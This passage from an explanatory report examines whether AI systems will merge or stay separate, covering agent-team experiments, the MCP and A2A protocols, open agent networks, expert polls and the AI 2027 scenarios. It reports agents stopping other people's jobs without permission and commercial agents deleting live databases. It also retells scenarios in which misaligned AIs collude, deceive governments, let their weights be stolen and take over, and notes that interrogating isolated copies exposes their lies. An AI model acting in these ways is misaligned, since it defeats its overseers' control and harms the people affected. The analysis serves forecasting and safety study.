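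To see why, the researchers split the runs by whether any agent had tested the whole program, found the harm and tried to fix it, then compared the two groups. The table shows, in percentage points, how many more sepsis cases each arrangement caught than the ordinary team, averaged over the models. It also shows how much of that gain these three behaviours don't explain.

| Arrangement | Gain over the ordinary team | Gain left unexplained |
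|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 24.1 | 3.9 |
| Team with a group chat | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| Team with a safety lead | 26.4 | 6.4 |
| Team with a safety document | 15.2 | 14.4 |
| Team with both lead and document | 31.8 | 12.0 |

The lead apparently helped because an agent now checked and repaired the whole program. The document hardly changed how often agents did this, and probably made each coder more cautious about its own part. The evidence for this explanation is good but not conclusive, because the researchers did not control which runs had these behaviours. They had another Claude model identify the behaviours in the transcripts, and told it how each run had ended. In the news task, the same behaviours consistently accounted for the gap in only one of the five models.

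The safety lead also helped in a less technical setting. Teams of 11 or 12 agents wrote consulting proposals, some for clients with dubious aims, such as getting around sanctions. When the agents ran on Claude Opus 4.1, a Claude model rated the teams' proposals as less ethical than a single agent's. Adding an ethics lead from outside the chain of command raised the teams' score above the single agent's.

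### One agent for each person, or one for everyone

The coders and their manager were working on the same job, but AI agents that work for different people may have to share something that all of those people want. In *Worse Together*, Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026) used 77 such scenarios to compare giving each person an agent that could message the others with having a single coordinator act for everybody. The table shows how close two Claude models came to the best possible result for the group.

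| Shared resource | Opus 5, coordinator | Opus 5, separate agents | Sonnet 5, coordinator | Sonnet 5, separate agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers' computing budget | 64% | 30% | 32% | 12% |
| Machines for testing code before a release | 92% | 81% | 93% | 78% |
| A clinic's full calendar | 84% | 71% | 74% | 65% |

In a fourth setting, personal assistants arranged meals and trips for groups in which one person had a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The coordinator honoured the request about twice as often as the separate agents did.

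The separate agents failed for different reasons in each setting. With the computing budget, many agents never acted, and the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did fell from 66 to 10 per cent as groups grew from four agents to sixteen. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other people's jobs without permission between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, which Opus 5 never did. These takeovers usually went with a better result for the group, though the people whose jobs were stopped might disagree that it was better.

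At the clinic, the agents had to find room for urgent patients by moving routine appointments. When each patient gave all the important facts in one call, separate agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 92.8 per cent of the time, close to the coordinator's 96.8 per cent. When the facts arrived over several calls, the separate agents succeeded 56.9 per cent of the time, while the coordinator succeeded 92.6 per cent of the time. Agents running on Opus 5 did better when they couldn't message each other and had only the calendar and the patients' shared notes.

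The personal assistants nearly always passed on the special request, but the agent that placed the order often hadn't read the message yet. Blocking orders while messages were unread fixed much of this. When the researchers reran failed cases, Opus 5's agents honoured 73 per cent of the requests with the block and 46 per cent without it. Letting only one lead agent place the order made almost no difference. However, groups that shared a computing budget recovered when a lead agent ranked jobs by value, and at the clinic, firmer instructions about booking raised Opus 5's agents to 95 per cent, above the coordinator's score. Separate agents can therefore do as well as one if somebody works out what is going wrong and has the power to change it.

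A coordinator also needs everyone's trust. It sees every request and decides who loses, which colleagues might accept and competing firms probably would not.

### From a few dozen agents to millions

The largest groups in these experiments, at the clinic, had 52 agents, and most groups had fewer than ten, so nobody can safely extend the results to millions. If the formula for turns held for a million agents, one task would take about 60 billion turns, or 60,000 per agent. People would never have so many agents discuss the same task. They would divide them into small groups, as firms and markets do, but no experiment here tests how thousands of such groups would affect one another. Studying large groups also takes a lot of compute. Running 74 of the scenarios in *Worse Together* once, with a separate Opus 5 agent for each person, takes about 3.4 billion tokens.

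The experiments are also short, so the agents don't have months to learn which partners are reliable, settle into habits or find ways around a rule. More time could make teams better or worse, since agents that learn whom to trust might also learn whom they can exploit.

The most important omission from these experiments is rival owners. Both safety studies used teams in which every agent ran on the same model, and the people in *Worse Together* wanted different things but had room to compromise. No agent in these studies worked for a company that would gain from another company's failure. The remedies also depend on the owners cooperating. In the retailer's case, a safety lead would need the right to change the search firm's agent and the coding firm's model, and neither firm has any reason to grant it.

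## How AI systems are being connected in practice

The experiments with agent teams did not include rival owners, but commercial systems normally have separate owners. The retailer, the search firm and the coding firm can each refuse a request, raise a price or shut a service down. Two protocols now specify how such systems can work together. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, connects an AI application to tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google released in April 2025, lets one agent give work to another.

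People's use of these protocols can show which connections are worth making under today's prices and rules, but not what much more capable systems would do, especially if those systems could choose their own partners and rewrite the rules.

### One request through the Model Context Protocol

Suppose the retailer's assistant needs rent data for two cities, and the search firm runs an MCP server, a program that makes the firm's data available to AI applications. A person usually adds the server to the assistant's list of servers. *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications* (Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi, 2026) examined 1,723 applications and found that 85.2 per cent keep this list in a settings file. Once the server is on the list, the assistant's software queries it for its available tools.

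The server replies with each tool's name, a description in ordinary language and the inputs it needs. *Tools* (2026), part of the official Model Context Protocol specification, gives the example of a tool called "get_weather", which takes a city or zip code and returns the current weather. The search firm's tool might take a city and a floor area. The firm can also show different tools to different callers, so a paying customer may see more tools than a visitor.

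The language model then reads the descriptions and chooses a tool. The specification recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse, and few developers follow this strictly. Only 37.2 per cent of the applications that Majeed and colleagues studied wait for approval before a tool runs. NextChat sends the model's request straight to the tool and only records it. ChatMCP shows a box that stays on the screen until the user allows or cancels the request.

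Other controls are more common. In 77.2 per cent of the applications, someone can switch servers or tools on and off in advance, and 90.8 per cent keep at least a partial log. An owner can usually decide beforehand which tools an AI may use, and find out afterwards what it did, without approving each step. All of these applications have public code, so commercial products may be stricter.

If nobody objects, the assistant's software sends the tool's name and the inputs, such as a city and an area of 200 square metres. The server searches and returns the rents. If the server needs more information, it returns a question, and the software repeats the request with the answer. If an input is invalid, such as a departure date in the past, the server returns an error message describing the mistake so that the model can try again.

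The two sides need to know very little about each other. The search firm doesn't learn why the retailer wants the rents unless the assistant mentions it, and its server may not retain anything from the previous request. In July 2026, the maintainers of the Model Context Protocol removed the opening handshake and made each request self-contained (*Key Changes*, 2026). For a job with several steps, such as filling a shopping basket, the server now issues a reference number that the model must include in each later request.

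The same release began to phase out "sampling", which let a server borrow the application's language model. Developers who want a model are now supposed to get one directly from a company that sells it. The first change makes it easier to run a server for many customers at once, and both changes make servers and applications less dependent on each other. So MCP has been moving away from merger even as more people use it.

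### One request through Agent2Agent

A tool does one fixed thing, but the retailer may want another firm's agent to do a whole job, such as finding three suitable sites and comparing their travel times. *A2A v1.0* (Ghumare, 2026) explains how an agent delegates such work.

The site agent's owner publishes an "agent card", a file at a standard address on its website. The card lists the agent's skills, the ways to reach it and the credentials a caller must present. The assistant reads the card, identifies itself and sends a message in plain text. In Ghumare's sample program, the message is a request for a route without tolls from Mountain View to San Francisco airport.

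The other agent may answer at once or open a task with its own number. The task goes from "submitted" to "working", and may pause while the agent waits for more information or for permission. It ends as completed, failed, cancelled or rejected. The assistant can check on the task from time to time, keep a connection open for updates, or ask for a notification. If the task succeeds, the agent returns the result, such as a report on the three sites.

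The designers of A2A assumed that neither agent would reveal how it works. The assistant sees the card and the task's number and progress, but not the site agent's model, memory, tools or plan. The site agent may well call several MCP servers to do the job without the retailer ever knowing. This lets companies cooperate without giving up trade secrets, but the retailer can judge the site agent only by its results.

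Since March 2026, an agent's owner has been able to sign the agent's card cryptographically so that callers can check who published it. The signature doesn't prove that the agent is any good. Ghumare remarks that the skill examples on a card are closer to product copy than to documentation, which is a problem because other agents use them to decide where to send work.

### Who controls the standards

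The standards have joined more closely than the systems that use them. In June 2025, Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation that looks after shared software. IBM's own protocol for communication between agents merged into A2A that August. In December 2025, Anthropic gave MCP to the Agentic AI Foundation, a new body within the Linux Foundation, as it announced in *Donating the Model Context Protocol and establishing of the Agentic AI Foundation*. A2A moved to the same body on 17 August 2026, as Axios reported in *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026).

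By then the Agentic AI Foundation had 247 member organisations, according to the Linux Foundation's *Agentic AI Foundation Welcomes 57 New Members* (2026). The newcomers included Alibaba, Visa and Wells Fargo. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) says that A2A's supporters include direct competitors, and argues that they would not stay together if one of them controlled the protocol. MCP's users also have some protection against sudden changes, because at least twelve months must now pass between the decision to retire a feature and its removal (McCaffrey, *MCP Graduates to Enterprise Infrastructure*, 2026).

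None of this puts the AI systems under one authority. The foundation maintains documents and shared code, but it can't switch off anyone's agent or make a company answer a request. Control is more concentrated inside individual companies. An MCP extension lets a company set, through its central login system, which servers its employees' AI applications may use, so one department can cut off a supplier for the whole company.

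### Published connectors and used ones

The most impressive figures for MCP are for downloads of software development kits, the code libraries programmers use to build both sides of a connection. Anthropic reported more than 97 million downloads a month when it gave the protocol away. By July 2026 the figure was close to half a billion, according to a Model Context Protocol blog post (2026). The first figure covers two programming languages and the second apparently covers four, so downloads probably grew somewhat more slowly than these numbers suggest. A download also doesn't show that anybody connected anything, since an automated process can download the same library many times.

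Counting published projects gives much smaller numbers. *A Two-Dimensional Study of the Model Context Protocol* (Chidambaram, Dalle Lucca Tosi and Cabot, 2026) found 148,919 different projects mentioning MCP on GitHub, a site where programmers publish code. More than 4,000 were empty, and over 11,000 others contained no code. The researchers then kept only projects with at least three stars (a user's mark of approval), three contributors or 50 recorded changes. That left 33,319, or 22 per cent, and nearly all of a sample they checked by hand were genuine.

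The number of new projects peaked in March 2026. The researchers' filter may explain part of the decline since then, because recent projects have had less time to collect stars.

*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026) came closer to measuring use. Stein, of the UK AI Security Institute, identified 19,388 genuine MCP servers, which offer 177,436 tools in total. He could match 3,854 of the servers to download records from November 2024 to February 2026. People download a very different mix of servers from the one developers publish.

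| Kind of tool | Share of published tools | Share of downloads |
|---|---|---|
| For software development and other IT work | 67% | 90% |
| Able to change something, such as a file | 36% | 65% |
| General-purpose, such as control of a web browser | 14% | 45% |
| From registered companies | 5% | 58% |

A few tools from established companies account for most downloads, and most of the people downloading them seem to be programmers. Tools that can change things have also become much more popular, up from 27 per cent of downloads in November 2024.

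The servers that Stein could match had about 78 million downloads in total over sixteen months, fewer than the development kits had in one month at the end of 2025. His count leaves out servers that run remotely and need no download, and it doesn't measure how often people used a tool after installing it. He suggests that the figures may mostly show what developers are trying out.

Some MCP servers that are open to the internet don't stay reachable for long. *Exposed by Design* (2026) searched for such servers and confirmed about 640 that responded, whereas an earlier estimate had found more than 21,000. The search was not exhaustive, so the rest may still have been running. But of 464 servers that answered in one round, 193 were unreachable about three days later. An agent that relied on servers like these would keep losing access to them.

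Direct measures of use are rarer. Honeycomb, a company that helps engineers monitor software, says agents now make nearly 20 per cent of its monthly interactive queries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace for AI models, requests involving tools made up about 15 per cent of all text processed by late 2025, according to a study that Stein cites. These figures show that agents regularly call outside systems, but each covers only one company's customers.

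Most of these outside systems are probably not AI. Chidambaram and colleagues cite a study that found 89 per cent of 116 official MCP servers relied at least partly on an interface that the company already offered to ordinary programs. The servers typically exposed only 19 per cent of what that interface could do. An MCP link like this lets a language model use a calendar or a database. This makes the model more useful but doesn't join it to another AI, and the calendar works just as well without the link.

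A2A is more relevant to the joining of AI systems, but there is less evidence of its use. The Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026) reports that the number of supporting organisations tripled in a year, and that Google, Microsoft and Amazon have built A2A into their cloud services. It does not count the tasks carried out through A2A, and a company can support a standard without using it.

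The clearest example of A2A in use comes from China, where Huawei uses it to connect Celia, the assistant on its phones, with agents inside other companies' apps. Celia can hand an app's agent a long job or ask it for recommendations. Tencent's WeChat is adopting the same method so that a phone's assistant can start a message or a call, with authorisation on both sides. In these cases, AI systems from different companies work together because the phone's owner asked, not to pursue a joint project of their own. The Agentic AI Foundation, which promotes A2A, does not say how often people use these features.

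AI systems are also starting to help build the connections. Stein found signs of AI assistance in 6 per cent of new MCP servers in January 2025 and 62 per cent in February 2026. He could detect only assistance that left a labelled trace, so the true share is probably higher. AI assistance makes it easier to link systems, which lowers one of the transaction costs that keep specialists apart. Human developers presumably still decide what most of these servers are for.

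### The earlier attempt to connect AI modules

Researchers tried to solve much the same problem nearly twenty years before MCP. *Integrated A.I. systems* (Thórisson, 2007) argued that general intelligence requires many different mechanisms working closely together, and that AI researchers were not taking the work of combining them seriously. Students built programs for speech or vision and then left, and their successors had to write them again. Thórisson estimated that this slowed research by a factor of ten or more.

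His remedy included OpenAIR, a shared format for messages and a way of delivering them. Modules posted messages to a common board, and each module subscribed to the kinds it needed. A gesture-recognition program could thus send its results to a speech program, even if the two used different programming languages and ran on different computers. In one project, five master's students took nine weeks to build a virtual character that people could meet in a real room through special glasses. Ten others used the same tools to build a simulation of a market economy in four weeks, with more than 40 modules running on six computers.

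OpenAIR did not become a general standard for AI. A consortium called Mindmakers took over the specification from the company that first wrote it, and a few universities used it. By April 2024, the publisher's page for Thórisson's paper showed only ten citations. Thórisson himself had lost faith in the plan to assemble a general intelligence from hand-built pieces. In *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I.*, he wrote that successes in robotics had made people optimistic about this approach, but that it was unlikely to work.

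MCP may have spread so much further than OpenAIR mainly because language models can read. OpenAIR could deliver a message about a gesture, but a programmer still had to program the receiving module to interpret it. Thórisson recognised that agreeing on what messages mean would be far harder than agreeing on how to deliver them. An MCP server describes its tools in English, so a model can often use a tool that the model's developers had never heard of. Unlike OpenAIR, MCP also had the backing of large companies and a lot of paying customers for AI.

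MCP's popularity tells us little about whether a mind can be assembled from separate parts, because MCP succeeded at an easier task. Thórisson wanted modules so closely linked that nobody could understand one without knowing the state of the others, because he thought minds worked that way. An MCP server that keeps no record of a request after answering it is only loosely linked to the program that sent it.

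### Prototypes of open agent networks

Some researchers want to build networks that any agent can join, rather than only linking known partners. *Holos* (Nie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes a platform meant to hold millions of agents. A user types a request, an orchestrator divides it into smaller tasks, and a kind of market matches the tasks to agents. Outside agents can join by publishing an A2A card.

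The number of agents on such a platform can be misleading. Holos creates its own agents by combining a role, a qualifier and a task, such as a senior analyst who cares about privacy and draws charts for financial reports. A language model then writes several character profiles for each combination. Each agent is only a database entry until a task arrives, when the platform gives it a language model and picks tools for it from more than 8,000 MCP servers. A million such agents could be profiles built from the same template and run on a handful of models.

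Nie and colleagues argue that AGI is more likely to come from a network like this than from one large model. They rely partly on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning method beats any other on average across all possible tasks. But the theorem gives no reason to prefer many agents to one, because a network of agents is also a learning method and the theorem applies to it equally. People also don't need help with all possible tasks, most of which would look like random noise.

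In *Distributed General-Purpose Agent Networks*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) at Shenzhen University propose an agent network with no central platform. They compare it with a file-sharing network, which only has to find out who has a particular file. An agent network may have to find a participant that can analyse a dataset, write a report and draw the figures, and that can also be trusted with the data.

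In one design, an agent broadcasts a short summary of the job, and other agents decide whether it suits them. Those that respond prove who they are, and the parties check one another's reputations before agreeing on how to divide the work and the reward. Each agent has a separate reputation for each subject, because it could otherwise earn trust by translating honestly and then use that trust to cheat at trading.

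Zhang and colleagues report that they simulated the search for partners and the reputation system, and built a prototype of the identity check. The part that would write rules for cooperation is only a design, and nobody has deployed all the parts together as a network. The short lives of internet-facing MCP servers could be a problem for such a network, because a partner that disappears within three days has no time to earn a reputation and little to lose by cheating.

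### Shared models and shared owners

Companies can also end up with related AI systems without exchanging any messages. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies that use Chinese models with downloadable weights. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (The Record, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the report's examples. The companies like these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and capable.

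A company that downloads a model can run its copy on its own computers, train it further and keep the results private, and the Chinese developer cannot switch it off. Two American rivals that start from the same model might be able to merge their weights if they wanted to, but until then their systems are separate.

The House chairs also warn that removing the models later would take years. If so, the companies depend on a component someone else built, even though its maker has no part in running their products. Such dependence can spread through an industry without anyone planning it.

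One company could also control several AI systems that have little in common. SpaceX absorbed xAI, the developer of the Grok models, in February 2026, but it had no leading language model of its own for Grok to merge with. SpaceX also bought Cursor and had renamed the tool Grok Build by early December, as DevOps.com reported in *SpaceX Renames Cursor Grok Build...* (2026).

These deals merged companies. The new name puts Cursor under the Grok brand but doesn't show which models it runs, and a coding tool can offer models from several developers. The purchase gave Grok's owner a product whose maker had been building on a Chinese model. SpaceX could now merge the AI systems by training one model on both businesses' knowledge and retiring the others, or it could keep them separate for as long as customers prefer a choice. Common ownership makes merging the systems easier, because one management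 can now order it, but doesn't guarantee it.

### What keeps systems apart

Secrecy has shaped the protocols. A2A would be more powerful if agents could inspect one another's memory and plans, as some laboratory methods for linking models require, but its designers left this out because companies would not agree to it. Similar caution may explain why the official MCP servers exposed only a fifth of what they could, although their developers might simply have started with the features customers wanted most.

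Security risks give companies another reason to keep their systems separate. Stein lists cases in which agents in commercial use deleted live databases and exposed hundreds of thousands of patient records. These accidents happened because the agents had tools that could take irreversible actions. A hospital that connects its records to an outside agent takes on that risk, and may be held responsible for the harm whichever company's system made the mistake. MCP's developers have responded by tightening the rules on identity. An application must not reuse login details from one authorisation service with another, and it must treat descriptions of a tool's behaviour as untrusted unless they come from a server it trusts.

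Such rules make connections safer, but they also require separate permission for each new partner. According to the Model Context Protocol blog, developers spend more time on authorisation than on any other part of connecting a system. A common message format doesn't remove this work, because two companies that use the same protocol still have to decide what each may do with the other's data.

Competition law makes it easier for rival companies to let their AI systems exchange messages than to bring those systems under one owner. Rivals can usually agree on a technical standard in an open organisation such as the Linux Foundation, which is one reason so many of them belong to it. If one leading laboratory tried to buy another, competition authorities would probably examine the deal closely and might block it.

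National rivalry separates the leading models more clearly than any other barrier. OpenAI doesn't offer ChatGPT in China, and Anthropic doesn't offer Claude there, so a Chinese company can't simply add either to its product as an American company can. The House chairs want to keep Chinese models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models to replace them. If Congress and the government follow their advice, some American companies will have to choose between using a cheap Chinese model and selling to the government.

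Standards move between China and the United States much more easily. Huawei's phones use a protocol that began at Google, and Alibaba has joined a foundation that oversees one from Anthropic. A protocol contains no model weights or customer data and doesn't require anyone to connect to a particular system, so governments have less reason to object to it. Chinese and American agents could therefore come to use the same protocols even if their owners or the law prevented them from communicating with each other.

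## What surveys and scenarios predict, and why they differ

To judge what much more capable AI systems would do, forecasters have to rely on expert opinion and on scenarios, which are detailed stories of how events might unfold.

### A poll of AI researchers

Emerj's *Will Artificial Intelligence Form a Singleton* reports whether AI researchers expect AI to unite or fragment as it develops. Emerj, a market research firm, interviewed 32 people with PhDs. About 58 per cent of the answers were fragmentation, 21 per cent were uniting, and 21 per cent were neither or both. These percentages can't come from 32 answers, since 18 of 32 is 56 per cent and 19 is 59. They fit 24 answers split 14, 5 and 5, so eight interviewees may not have given a usable answer to this question.

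Emerj doesn't date the survey or explain how it chose the participants and sorted their answers. A reference to tensions over the rollout of 5G phone networks suggests the survey dates from about 2019 or 2020, before ChatGPT. One participant was Robin Hanson, the economist from the 2008 debate, so the firm used the term "AI researcher" fairly loosely.

The most common reason for expecting fragmentation, which about four people gave, was competition between companies and countries. James Hughes thought a Chinese government AI was unlikely to merge with one from Google or Russia. About three people expected AIs to communicate without merging, as independent minds have always done. Hanson answered that coordination is very hard, and that civilisation is learning it too slowly for AIs to coordinate easily worldwide. Others pointed to technical limits. Roger Schank argued that a program for predicting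 horse races needs a lot of knowledge about racing, most of which would be useless for running a business. One language model can now help with both, which weakens his argument.

Those who expected AI to unite disagreed about how. Roman Yampolskiy thought AIs would converge on the best algorithms and shared data. Igor Baikalov thought an intelligent system would want to reduce disorder and manage resources efficiently. Eyal Amir expected small companies to fail and a central hub to take all the data. This would not require systems to merge, because the winner would outlast its rivals.

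Even if Emerj had chosen its participants at random, 14 answers out of 24 would be consistent with between 39 and 76 per cent of the field expecting fragmentation. If the eight missing people had all expected AI to unite, the result would have been 14 to 13. The participants may also have been unusual, since people who agree to discuss superhuman AI probably differ from those who decline.

Survey results depend on the wording of the question as much as on the sample. Emerj counted a world as united if one intelligence directed the other AIs, even if they remained separate programs. Under that definition, a network of thousands of specialist AIs would be united if an orchestrator directed them and fragmented if no AI directed the others. A poll would be more useful if it had a separate question for each kind of joining, with a date and a test, such as whether a single party will be able to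 switch off all the leading systems by 2040.

### The merger in *AI 2027*

In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and several colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that describes the arrival of superintelligence almost month by month. In both of its endings, the leading American and Chinese AIs jointly design a new AI, Consensus-1, to replace them.

The story follows an invented American company, OpenBrain. In 2027 it builds Agent-4, which is better at AI research than any human but has different goals from those its makers intended. In the first ending, OpenBrain keeps using it, and Agent-4 designs a successor that is loyal to Agent-4. This successor becomes a trusted adviser to the American government, while a Chinese AI gains a similar position in Beijing. By 2029 both countries have huge arsenals of new weapons. The two AIs then propose a treaty to replace themselves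 with a new AI, Consensus-1, supposedly built to want both countries to flourish. Consensus-1 actually serves a compromise between the two AIs' goals, and in 2030 it kills almost everyone with biological weapons.

In the second ending, humanity survives. OpenBrain shuts down Agent-4 and eventually builds Safer-4, which is aligned, meaning it wants what its makers intended. The Chinese AI, DeepCent-2, is still misaligned. It secretly admits this to Safer-4 and offers a deal. Safer-4 gets most of the resources in space because its side is stronger, DeepCent-2 gets the rest, and Consensus-1 enforces the deal. The White House knows about the deal, but China's leaders hear only about a peace treaty.

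This is close to the merger that Dai proposed in 2008, and the split reflects each side's strength, much as one would expect from bargaining theory. *AI 2027* adds a way to stop either side from cheating during the replacement. Factories make chips that can run only Consensus-1, and both countries install them at the same pace. If one country breaks the agreement when 30 per cent of its systems have switched, it has to fight that 30 per cent as well as everything the other country has. A secret data centre is also risky, because the country's own new AIs would hunt for it.

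The plan works only if several things are true at once.

| Assumption | How the scenario meets it | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Only a few AIs matter | One AI dominates in each country | Several companies may stay level |
| An AI can choose its successor's goals | AIs solve the problem within a year or two | Nobody can do this reliably today |
| Each side can check the successor | Both sides design it and its chips, and inspectors watch the replacement | The more capable side could hide a flaw |
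| Both AIs prefer a deal to a fight | War would cost both of them a lot | An AI that expects to pull ahead may prefer to wait |
| Both governments agree | They fear war and trust their AIs' advice | Neither may be willing to give up its own AI |

*What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a follow-up scenario from Kokotajlo's organisation, the AI Futures Project, describes a close race in which OpenBrain has two American rivals only a month behind it. Agent-4 lets Chinese hackers steal its weights and joins the leading Chinese AI in an arrangement the scenario compares to a corporate merger. Hundreds of thousands of copies of both AIs work throughout the Chinese company. Neither AI can seize power without the other, so neither has a reason to betray its partner.

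That arrangement is no longer enough once an aligned American AI is about to overtake them both. The three AIs agree to divide space, with half going to the Chinese AI and a quarter each to Agent-4 and the American AI, and design Consensus-1 to enforce the split. Making enough of the special chips takes nearly a year. For the first few months, governments have to shut down about 90 per cent of the world's AI computing power, because less disruptive ways to check that nobody is training a new AI aren't ready. Auditors later use tamper-resistant devices to confirm this, and the data centres gradually come back online.

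The two scenarios reach the same successor from different starting points, but they aren't independent evidence for it, because the later scenario's main writer took Consensus-1 from *AI 2027* after trying two other endings that ran into problems. The writer wasn't sure whether settling on the same ending reflected something about the world or a lack of imagination. The writer also thought the deal could easily have collapsed into world war, and chose the version in which it holds partly because that was easier to model.

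### Revisions and criticisms

*AI 2027* treated 2027 as the single most likely year for superhuman AI when it was published, but the median forecasts behind it were later. Those forecasts have since moved in both directions. HotNews.ro's *Expertul în AI care a făcut o previziune sumbră* (2026), a summary of a Guardian article, reports that at the start of 2026 they had moved back to the early 2030s for AI that codes autonomously and to 2034 for superintelligence. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then reported an earlier date from Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*. He moved his median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human programmers from late 2029 to mid-2028.

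*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) estimates that by mid-2026 AI was progressing at roughly 70 to 90 per cent of the speed in the forecasters' scenario. It also gives forecasts that assume only technical limits slow AI down. The update counts as a miss the scenario's prediction that China would combine its AI projects into one by mid-2026, because the forecasters thought they would have heard if this had happened.

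That miss may matter more for the question of merger than the dates do. Two AIs can make a deal for their countries only if each controls most of its country's computing power. If China and the United States each keep several strong laboratories, a shared successor would need the agreement of perhaps eight parties, any of which might do better by staying out. The measures of speed offer little evidence about this, so the scenario could be right about when AI automates programming and still be wrong about what two superintelligences would do.

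HotNews.ro also reports two outside criticisms. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, dismissed the scenario as science fiction. Malcolm Murray, who helped write the International AI Safety Report, thought AI would need many more practical skills to bring about such events, and that real-world inertia would delay them. Murray's point is more substantial, especially for Consensus-1, because replacing most of the world's AI chips would require factories, inspectors and armies. But inertia would only delay a merger, and is not evidence that the AIs would decide against one.

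In the second ending, Agent-4 lets people shut it down without a fight, which Kokotajlo has conceded is another flaw. The follow-up scenario corrects this.

### Collectives as one route among four

*From AGI to ASI*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, describes four routes from human-level AI to superintelligence, which it treats as a system more capable than large organisations of people. Developers could scale up existing kinds of AI, developers could find a new kind, AIs could improve themselves, or superintelligence could emerge from a very large collective of agents. Several of these could happen at once.

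The case for taking collectives seriously rests partly on how quickly the number of AI copies could grow. The paper estimates that each year, computing per dollar grows about 1.5 times, spending on chips grows 2.5 times, and better methods let the same amount of computing do three times as much. Together these multiply to about 11, which the paper rounds down to 10. At that rate, for every copy of an AI that can run today, 10 billion could run in ten years, which is more than the number of people alive. The paper warns that the trend may not last and that better AIs may each need much more computing power, which would reduce the number that could run.

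Someone or something would have to organise all those copies. *From AGI to ASI* leaves open which forms of organisation would arise, and its cost forecasts could support either side. It predicts that today's AI abilities will become a commodity and that buyers will be able to switch suppliers easily. A task that costs $1 billion in computing today would cost about $250,000 in six years if the cost fell fourfold each year. A buyer who can easily switch suppliers has little reason to merge with one. But a company could also use the cheap computing to run billions of copies of its own model, as Dai imagined in 2019, and need no suppliers.

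Evans and colleagues are more confident that intelligence will stay spread across many minds. They argue that people who expect a single giant mind will design policies to prevent something that may never exist, and neglect the rules and institutions that a society of AIs would need. The DeepMind paper gives less reason for that confidence, because two of its four routes could lead to one very capable system as easily as to many. It also shares an author, Matija Franklin, with the patchwork hypothesis paper, so the two are not independent.

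### Five points on which forecasters differ

Most of the disagreement comes down to five questions.

| Question | A view that favours one system | A view that favours many |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a merger? | Emerj counts AIs as united if one intelligence directs them | Evans and colleagues expect trillions of connected agents, but describe a society and not a mind |
| How fast will connection costs fall? | Tomašev and colleagues think common standards could bring them close to zero | Klein and Wieczorek expect the cost of checking to grow with the number of tasks |
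| Will general models absorb specialists? | Amir expects only large companies to survive | Drexler expected specialised services to cover practically every task |
| Can AIs make binding deals? | In *AI 2027*, a jointly designed successor enforces the deal | Hotz doubts that complex systems can prove anything about one another |
| Will owners and states permit it? | In *AI 2027*, governments accept the successor to avoid a war | Hughes doubts that a Chinese government AI would merge with Google's |

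If AI systems become very easy to connect, they will exchange more messages, but by Coase's logic their owners will have less reason to merge them. If general models absorb specialized ones, the number of systems may shrink from thousands to five or six. Whether those would then combine depends on the answers to the last two questions.

These questions also have the least evidence. Researchers can measure connection costs and count specialists now, but nobody has seen a negotiation between two AIs powerful enough to ignore the courts.

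### Two forecasters with the same evidence

Suppose two forecasters, Ada and Ben, have read the same papers and accept that protocols are spreading, that researchers can average the weights of language models only when the models are closely related, and that AI agents cooperate well in games when software enforces their contracts. Each forecaster estimates the chance that a jointly designed successor will have replaced the leading American and Chinese AIs by 2045. They both break the question into four steps and estimate the chance of each step if the earlier ones have happened. Their numbers are invented for this example.

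| Step | Ada | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| AI far more capable than people exists in time | 80% | 80% |
| One system leads in each country | 70% | 40% |
| The two can make a binding deal, and want to | 80% | 20% |
| Both governments allow the replacement | 60% | 15% |
| All four | 27% | 1% |

Ada's final figure is 28 times Ben's, although they agree about how soon AI will advance and differ by at most a factor of four on any step. They read the game experiments differently, though neither has made an arithmetic error or ignored a study. Ada takes the experiments as a sign that AIs will cooperate as soon as they can enforce a deal, while Ben notes that the researchers enforced the deals and that rival superintelligences would have nobody to enforce theirs.

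New evidence would bring Ada and Ben closer only slowly. Suppose researchers find that two AIs of different designs can verify a small successor, a result twice as likely if binding deals are possible as if they aren't. Ada's estimate for the third step should rise from 80 to 89 per cent and Ben's from 20 to 33, making their final answers 30 per cent and just under 2. Even if somebody proved that the AIs could and would make a binding deal, Ada would be at 34 per cent and Ben at 5, because they would still disagree about the number of leading systems and about governments.

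Ben's estimate for the last step may also be too low. He is thinking of today's governments, which guard their technology. But an AI that could design a successor its rival would trust would probably also be very good at persuasion, and in *AI 2027* such AIs have spent months advising the governments that have to approve the deal. If Ben raises his estimate for that step to 50 per cent, his final answer triples to about 3 per cent. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps as if they were independent tends to underestimate the chance of a merger.

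If the question were instead whether agents from rival American companies will often work under one orchestrator by 2045, Ada and Ben might both say 95 per cent. A journalist could report that experts are nearly certain AI systems will join together, or that they disagree wildly, depending on which question Ada and Ben answered.

### Why one merger can look both dangerous and safe

Forecasters who agree that a merger is likely may still disagree about whether to welcome it. The first ending of *AI 2027* illustrates the main worry. Once Consensus-1 has replaced the two AIs it came from, no other AI is left to notice what it is planning or to resist. It can wait until it is sure of success, and people take the long peace as proof that it is safe.

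Separate systems can expose one another. In the second ending, the researchers cut the link that lets copies of Agent-4 share their thoughts, then question isolated copies about the same research. The copies can't coordinate their lies and contradict one another, which gives the researchers the evidence to shut Agent-4 down. The scenario is fictional, but police use the same method on suspects. Evans and colleagues want a similar check in government because they think no intelligence should regulate itself. For example, a labour department's AI might audit the AI that a company uses for hiring.

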